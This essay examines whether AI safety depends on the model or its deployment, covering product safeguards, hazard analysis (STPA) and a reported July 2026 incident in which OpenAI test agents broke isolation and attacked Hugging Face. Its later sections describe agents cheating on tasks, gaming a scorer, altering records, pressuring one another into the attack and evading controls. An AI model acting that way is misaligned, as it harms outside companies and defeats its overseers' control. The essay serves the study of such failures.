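Claude, the language model in the Maven targeting system, also writes software, gives health advice and tells people how to register to vote. A general-purpose model like this can be built into thousands of products that its developer never sees, so the developer can't start from the hazards of each product, as engineers do for a model that only has to find stop signs. Developers still routinely test the safety of the model itself before release, but researchers disagree about how much such tests can show.

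### An email without its purpose

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where people will use it. Their main example is phishing, where a fraudster emails someone to get them to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be ordinary, such as a reminder that a project is due and a request to read the attached file. The harm is in the file, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model. To be sure of never helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

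Suppose people ask a model for a million such emails, and 1,000 of the requests come from fraudsters. If all the requests are worded alike, a model that refuses 90% of the fraudulent ones will also refuse 90% of the honest ones, or 899,100 emails. A more capable model would do no better, because nothing in the request separates the two groups. An email scanner can check the link. If it blocks 90% of the fraudulent emails and 1 in 1,000 honest ones, it stops the same number of frauds, 900, but blocks only 999 honest emails.

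Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model. They still want experts to attack models to find weaknesses, which developers call red teaming, but mainly as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outside groups to lead this work, because a developer that found its model could help hackers, and couldn't prevent it, would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

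Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to many other problems, such as accidents and bias. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also agree that it makes sense to study the model when the harm comes from people relying on bad legal or medical advice.

They originally listed another exception, intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew it because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still consider it worthwhile for a developer to block all nude images. A model that lacks context will refuse some honest users, and the argument leaves open whether that is acceptable, which depends on what those users lose. Many people would accept a model that never generates nudes, even though few would give up email to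 stop phishing.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask where people can judge safety and O'Keefe asks where they can improve it. Similarly, a factory can make Leveson's valve stronger without knowing where it will be used, but can't certify it as safe everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that red teaming and training models to behave well are not useless.

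### Parts for unknown machines

Dobbe (2022) reaches a similar position in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, starting with the difference between reliability and safety. For example, developers of crime-prediction software can adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test, but officers may still make more arrests in neighborhoods they already patrol heavily. Those arrests then become training data for the next version. Dobbe would count the police force and the source of the data as parts of the system, so that a hazard analysis can expose this loop.

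Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, extends the argument to general-purpose models. He is responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, which defines the safety of an AI system largely as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition confuses a model's reliability with safety. A face recognition system can be accurate and still help someone persecute a minority. Wrong weather forecasts rarely endanger an aircraft, because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that engineers should prefer simpler models, or other solutions, for many dangerous jobs.

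The premises support a narrower conclusion, that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use. Researchers can still test each product built on the model in its own setting, as they did with the generative AI tool in Kenyan clinics. Dobbe's preference for simpler models is sound where a simple model can do the job, but a simple model probably can't check a clinical officer's free-form notes. The charge that the field thinks only in technical terms is also harder to defend now. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records a consensus that safety depends on context, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient.

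*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. In upstream safety, developers test what a general-purpose model can do, have experts attack it, and retrain it or add safeguards. In downstream safety, engineers control the hazards of a particular setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force when it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

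Car suppliers already have to make parts without knowing which cars will use them. Under the standard ISO 26262, they can analyze a part as a "safety element out of context", meaning apart from any particular car. McDermid and colleagues find this difficult in practice because the supplier has to consider every way a carmaker might use the part. One of them advised on an electric motor that could be installed at all four wheels, on the rear axle and at each front wheel, or only at the rear. Even these three arrangements were harder to analyze than one actual design, and nobody could list all the uses of a language model.

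The model's developer can tell engineers how the model tends to go wrong. For example, it may do worse when conditions differ from those in its training data. This could endanger a car that crosses from France into Germany if the road signs differ in size or meaning, which the car's engineers can check. They also need to know what data the model learned from, so that they don't check the model with a second one trained on the same data.

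McDermid and colleagues point out that attackers can get past some models' safeguards in tens of percent of tests, while traditional safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations. But they add that nobody can tell whether a model's failure rate is acceptable without knowing what the model is for.

### The same answer for different people

Context can matter even when nobody misuses the model. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users with particular profiles. The same answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user and 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, but only about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable,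 who might be heavily in debt, chronically ill and isolated. In a second experiment, adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not fully close the gap.

The exact scores mean little, because the researchers did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and a rater that knows a user is vulnerable might mark down any answer. The direction of the result is still believable, because advice to pay off a loan by spending less on food is sensible for someone who eats out every night but dangerous for someone who already skips meals. A developer could reduce the problem by training the model to ask about the user first, but a debt charity that already has the client's file could do more.

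### One model in several products

The clearest evidence that a model's safety depends on the product is Anthropic's release of one underlying model as two products in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, detected requests related to hacking, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities, and redirected them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted security organizations without the safeguards against hacking. Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, while Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model.

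Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release a model of this class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios also reported that the company kept the split in September for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

This arrangement supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask the model to find the flaws in a program, and the model can't distinguish between them. By checking who they are before giving them access, Anthropic can at least roughly separate the two.

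The public product's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. If the share was exactly 5% and one session in 10,000 was malicious, 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be harmless, even if the classifiers caught every malicious one. Users in those harmless sessions would get the weaker model's answer, which is still much better than a refusal.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both products. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities, so it suspended both products for everyone. It responded with a new classifier rather than a new model. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic also found that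 weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of comparison because it shows how much danger a model adds beyond what is already available.

A safeguard built into one product is missing from other products that use the same model. In January 2024, the news organization Proof News and its partners tested how five models answered voting questions. They used developer interfaces, through which other companies build the models into their own products. Many answers were wrong. A Meta spokesman told Fortune that the findings were "meaningless" because people normally use a chatbot.

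Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a second test, on consumer chatbots. Meta's and Google's chatbots now gave stock answers that were not wrong. Through the developer interface, GPT-4 had said that a Texas voter could wear a hat with Donald Trump's slogan to the polls. The free version of ChatGPT, which used the older GPT-3.5, correctly said that Texas bans such clothing near polling places. A product with an older model can therefore give the better answer, but the second test can't show how much each safeguard helped because it had only six questions and used some different models.

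Meta's objection was fair for its own chatbot, but "meaningless" is too strong, because people also use products that other companies build through the developer interface. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) shows how one company divides safeguards between the model and the product. Anthropic trains the model to be politically balanced, and this carries over in part to every product built on it. But the banner that directs American voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service, appears on Anthropic's own site, Claude.ai. Access to current facts depends on web search, which two of its models used for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterm elections when it was available. If another company builds a voting guide on the same model without search, the guide can't account for a polling place that moved last week.

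Safeguards in a product can still fail. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promised voting information from a specialist partner and live results from The Associated Press. But in May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study of four leading chatbots that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

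### What travels with the model

Some of a model's tendencies appear in every product built on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. The real-world effects were minimal, but any company that lets the same model use the web may inherit these tendencies.

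Suppose a model does something like this in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, and 1,000 companies each give it 10,000 tasks a day. Together they will have 100 incidents a day, but each company will see only about one every ten days and may dismiss it as a fluke. The model's developer is much more likely to notice the pattern, and can retrain the model once instead of leaving 1,000 companies to invent their own safeguards. This is the best argument for working on safety upstream. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, for example by deceiving people, and inferred that Fable 5 would misbehave about as often.

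A model's good test results are a reason to expect it to behave well in a product, but the company that builds the product still has to test it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that testers can't easily cover every situation in which a model might do harm, and that a few serious lapses can change the overall verdict. A model's behavior also depends strongly on the instructions, documents and tools that a product gives it, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

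A finding that a model can't do something dangerous is more useful across products, because a product can't use an ability its model lacks unless tools or further training supply it. Developers therefore test for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that models added much danger here, since the information was already online and the hard steps were in the laboratory. That argument is weaker now, because Anthropic reports that its models can carry out real scientific tasks and beat specialized models at predicting a property of viruses used in gene therapy. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the drawback of blocking such help. To be cautious, Anthropic diverted most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones.

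Claims that a model is unable to cause harm also depend on the system around it. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that this would take as much skill at hiding as a top human has. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

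The reviewers also rejected the premise about hiding. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had hidden anything. The crash happened because the company could send updates straight to those computers and its ordinary checks failed. A model with modest abilities could do similar damage if someone gave it the same access.

The model matters most when a developer publishes its weights, the internal numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's classifiers and account checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer also can't suspend the model the way Anthropic suspended Fable 5. So before publishing the weights, the developer needs to know what the model could do with every safeguard removed.

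Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if defenses have to be outside the model anyway, publishing the weights may not make much difference to safety. That is true of an email scanner, which works whichever model wrote the email, but Fable 5's classifiers protect people only while users have to go through Anthropic. They do acknowledge one such advantage of keeping weights private, which is that the developer can monitor accounts. They also report that publishing weights added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. Models have become much better at these searches since 2024, so that estimate needs redoing for each new model.

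### Which questions belong where

The evidence suggests dividing the work roughly as follows.

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | The developer, before release |
| Does it produce material that is harmful in anyone's hands? | The developer |
| Does it deceive people or take actions nobody wanted? | The developer first, then each company that builds on the model, using its own tools and instructions |
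| Should this user get help with hacking or virology? | The company that runs the service, which can check who the user is |
| Is the answer right for this voter or patient today? | The company that builds the product |
| What happens if the answer is wrong? | That company, together with the organization that uses the product |

McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case with separate modules for the general-purpose model, any version trained for a specific purpose, and the whole system. The modules fit together only if the developer says which tools and safeguards were switched on when it tested the model. If the developer tested the model with a classifier and a hospital runs it without one, the hospital can't rely on the developer's test results.

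The developer may also change the model after the hospital has finished its own tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that a product's owner often doesn't control these updates. One update can replace a component in thousands of products overnight, so the companies that build them need advance notice, a list of known changes in behavior, and the option to keep the old version until they repeat their tests.

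## Can hazard analysis be applied to AI agents and the companies that build them?

Companies that develop AI models also use them. Their staff give agents access to internal code and computers, and test new models long before the public can try them. Since 2022, researchers have tried STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, on AI products, agents and the companies that build them.

### First trials

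In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies for their first impressions of STPA and the older method FMEA (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The interviewees liked the methods' structure, but one product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at." A research scientist said it was hard to get anyone to write down a model of the entire system, which STPA requires. Many wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would adopt it, and some doubted that either method could handle a machine learning model with no defined use.

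Most of the same researchers then applied both methods to software that turns text into pictures in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. Each method produced 22 items for the preparation of training data. Both showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English ones, many of which come from marginalized groups. Only STPA showed that the team setting the filtering rules might deliver them too late for the engineers to use. This is a useful result for a day or two of work, but the researchers had no veteran safety engineer and called the study a proof of concept.

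### From a hazard to a rule

An agent can cause harm even when each of its tools works correctly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting with the user's permission, then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

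Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by starting with what each affected person could lose, in this case privacy. They derive the requirement that emails must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it. They then turn this into a rule that a separate program can enforce by checking each tool call before it runs. Like a hardware interlock, the program does not depend on the agent's good judgment. It blocks private data from going to anyone not entitled to see it and asks the user only about doubtful cases.

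Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a simplified mathematical model of the agent, using a tool that examines every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The tool quickly found a leak in the model without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee depends on correct labels, because an appointment wrongly marked as public would pass the check. They chose a narrow agent because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for one that can do almost anything.

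Other researchers are adapting STPA to more kinds of AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for control programs that learn by trial and error. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to language-model tools that help people do hazard analyses, and finds dangers such as a tool emailing its report before anyone has resolved the report's errors.

### The company as the system

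*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) studies an imagined AI company where an agent of unknown trustworthiness helps with research. The analysis lists six losses and 18 hazards, then looks for unsafe commands. For example, staff might shut the agent down too late because managers want the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them.

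Mylius compares the results with an existing safety case for the same scenario and finds causes that the safety case had not made explicit. This is weak evidence for STPA in particular, because the safety case was only a sketch, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined AI developers' published documents into a description of a typical developer and looked for missing controls. The documents named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody who could restrict or pause it and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. Companies may have people with these responsibilities but not mention them in published documents.

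They also looked for ways that ordinary work could weaken good safeguards. Over months, staff might grant exceptions, remove alerts that rarely fire, and ask the same number of reviewers to check more and more code. Each change could be reasonable and still reduce the margin for error. A new model can have the same effect overnight if the company tuned its safeguards to the old one.

These studies measured hazards found, hours spent, people's opinions, or whether rules held in a simplified model, but none measured accidents. The closest thing to evidence about outcomes is a Google pilot that Mylius describes, in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgment was made in hindsight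 and concerned outages rather than injuries or misbehaving agents.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research.

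The test helped cause the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. At least some were impossible, which the designers had not intended, and the agents rarely gave up.

Many agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got them, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

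The agents also influenced each other. One recognized that it should not harm a company outside the test and paused, but went ahead when another agent told it to. Some refused to take part. Of 533 agents that were in contact before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents in a hacking test but, according to OpenAI, advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, security staff closed the route they had found, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19.

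### What could an analysis have flagged?

An analyst could have applied STPA's four questions to the two most important commands in the test:

| How the command could be unsafe | Start or resume the test | Stop the test |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Nobody learns how well the model can hack before its release. | Staff see agents exceeding their limits but let them continue. |
| Given in the wrong state | Some tasks are impossible, or nobody is monitoring the agents. | Staff interrupt a harmless test and lose the results. |
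| Given too early or too late | The test resumes before staff understand an earlier incident. | The agents have already reached another company's computers. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Agents keep trying long after they could learn anything useful. | Testing restarts while material left by earlier agents is still there. |

Several of these things happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an incident close to the last one, in which a different model regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using material left by earlier agents. But such a table is easy to fill in after reading the accident reports.

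Analyses written before the incident are a fairer test. Mylius had already listed agents creating unauthorized communication channels as a hazard, and Carlucci and colleagues had pointed out that the published documents gave nobody clear authority to pause a model. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run. These are successes, but Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps, and a list that long will match part of almost any incident.

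The earlier work also had gaps. Mylius counted only losses to the AI company and left the internet outside the system, so an analyst using the same diagram might not have considered harm to Hugging Face. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues acknowledge in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that their framework does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents.

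Without predicting the details, analysts could have assumed that the isolation would sometimes fail and asked what would then protect other companies. No hazard analysis could have identified the unknown software flaws that the agents exploited, and it probably would not have predicted that agents would drop their own tasks to help a group. One of the investigators titled a personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

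The number of agents made this assumption reasonable. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others. If they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

A developer who tested the same model by itself 100 times would have only a 1% chance of seeing this behavior. Once one agent has found a way, the others only have to notice it to do the same.

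OpenAI had other safeguards that it did not use in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though that system may have benefited from hindsight. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Testing a model without its safeguards is a sensible way to measure its abilities, but it requires stronger protection around the model.

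### Organizations and agents with goals

The missed warnings fit a pattern that Kroll, Smart and colleagues describe in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). They argue that before disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people usually knew of the dangers but did not act, because of incentives, constant rushing, or a culture that discouraged bad news. Some people at OpenAI knew about the agents' communication, but the information did not reach the right people in a form they understood. OpenAI resumed the tests two days after opening a security incident, which might suggest haste, but its account doesn't establish that commercial pressure was to blame.

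Kroll and colleagues advise companies to appoint critics to challenge safety claims. A critic achieves little without protection and real influence, so they want organizations to agree in advance which concerns would settle a decision. Such an agreement might have changed the decision on June 27.

They also reject much of the work on extreme risks from AI. In their view, it treats AI as a danger in itself and draws attention away from the organizations that build and use it. They see alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend, as mainly a way to improve one component.

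The main objection is that an agent that may pursue its own goals is unlike a valve or an ordinary operator. Kroll and colleagues assume that people working in a system generally act in good faith. One of the methods Carlucci and colleagues used relies on a similar assumption about machines, and they warn that it would not hold for an agent that deliberately tried to evade its controls. In July, many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and continued. Unlike a valve, an agent can also alter the record of what it has done. METR found altered records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though these were small tests aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people.

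Hazard analysis can still be applied to agents despite this objection. Human employees can falsify records too, and auditors plan for it by checking independent sources. Analysts can likewise assume that an agent might work against its controls. But the objection shows why alignment matters more than the reliability of an ordinary part. If every agent had refused, as some did, the same weak safeguards would not have led to an attack.

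The incident makes it harder to dismiss agents acting against their developer's wishes as hypothetical. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems. The incident does not settle the argument about extreme risks, because Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their framework would apply at all to AI far more capable than today's.

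### What developers now require

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they state what they will do when a model develops certain dangerous abilities. California's law SB 53 requires such a framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks. Mylius reviewed the frameworks in 2025 and found that they mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards.

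After the incident, OpenAI adopted stricter rules for the system around its models. It now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also separating its networks so that one breach should not open a path to the internet. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

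The pause rule puts the burden of proof in the right place. Stopping a test usually harms nobody, unlike stopping a ventilator, so a false alarm wastes only time and computing. Half an hour is also far better than the eleven days between the agents' first message in July and the alert that led to the investigation. But it is still a long time for agents that exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

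Safety cases need a similarly wide scope. In July, the agents escaped during the kind of testing that supplies evidence for a safety case, so a case that covered only the model's release would have come too late. Developers therefore need to show that a test is safe before they start it.

A framework also can't show whether its safeguards still work months after the company wrote it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers regularly report how long staff take to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions to the rules have built up. An outside auditor could see the full figures in confidence, since publishing them might help attackers. Current AI laws generally do not require this.

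Outside investigators need access to the organization too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations that trace misbehavior back to training and check whether the planned fixes would work. For the July incident, METR agreed to answer seven questions, nearly all about the agents and the test. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. By contrast, the federal investigation of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe also covered how the company managed safety.
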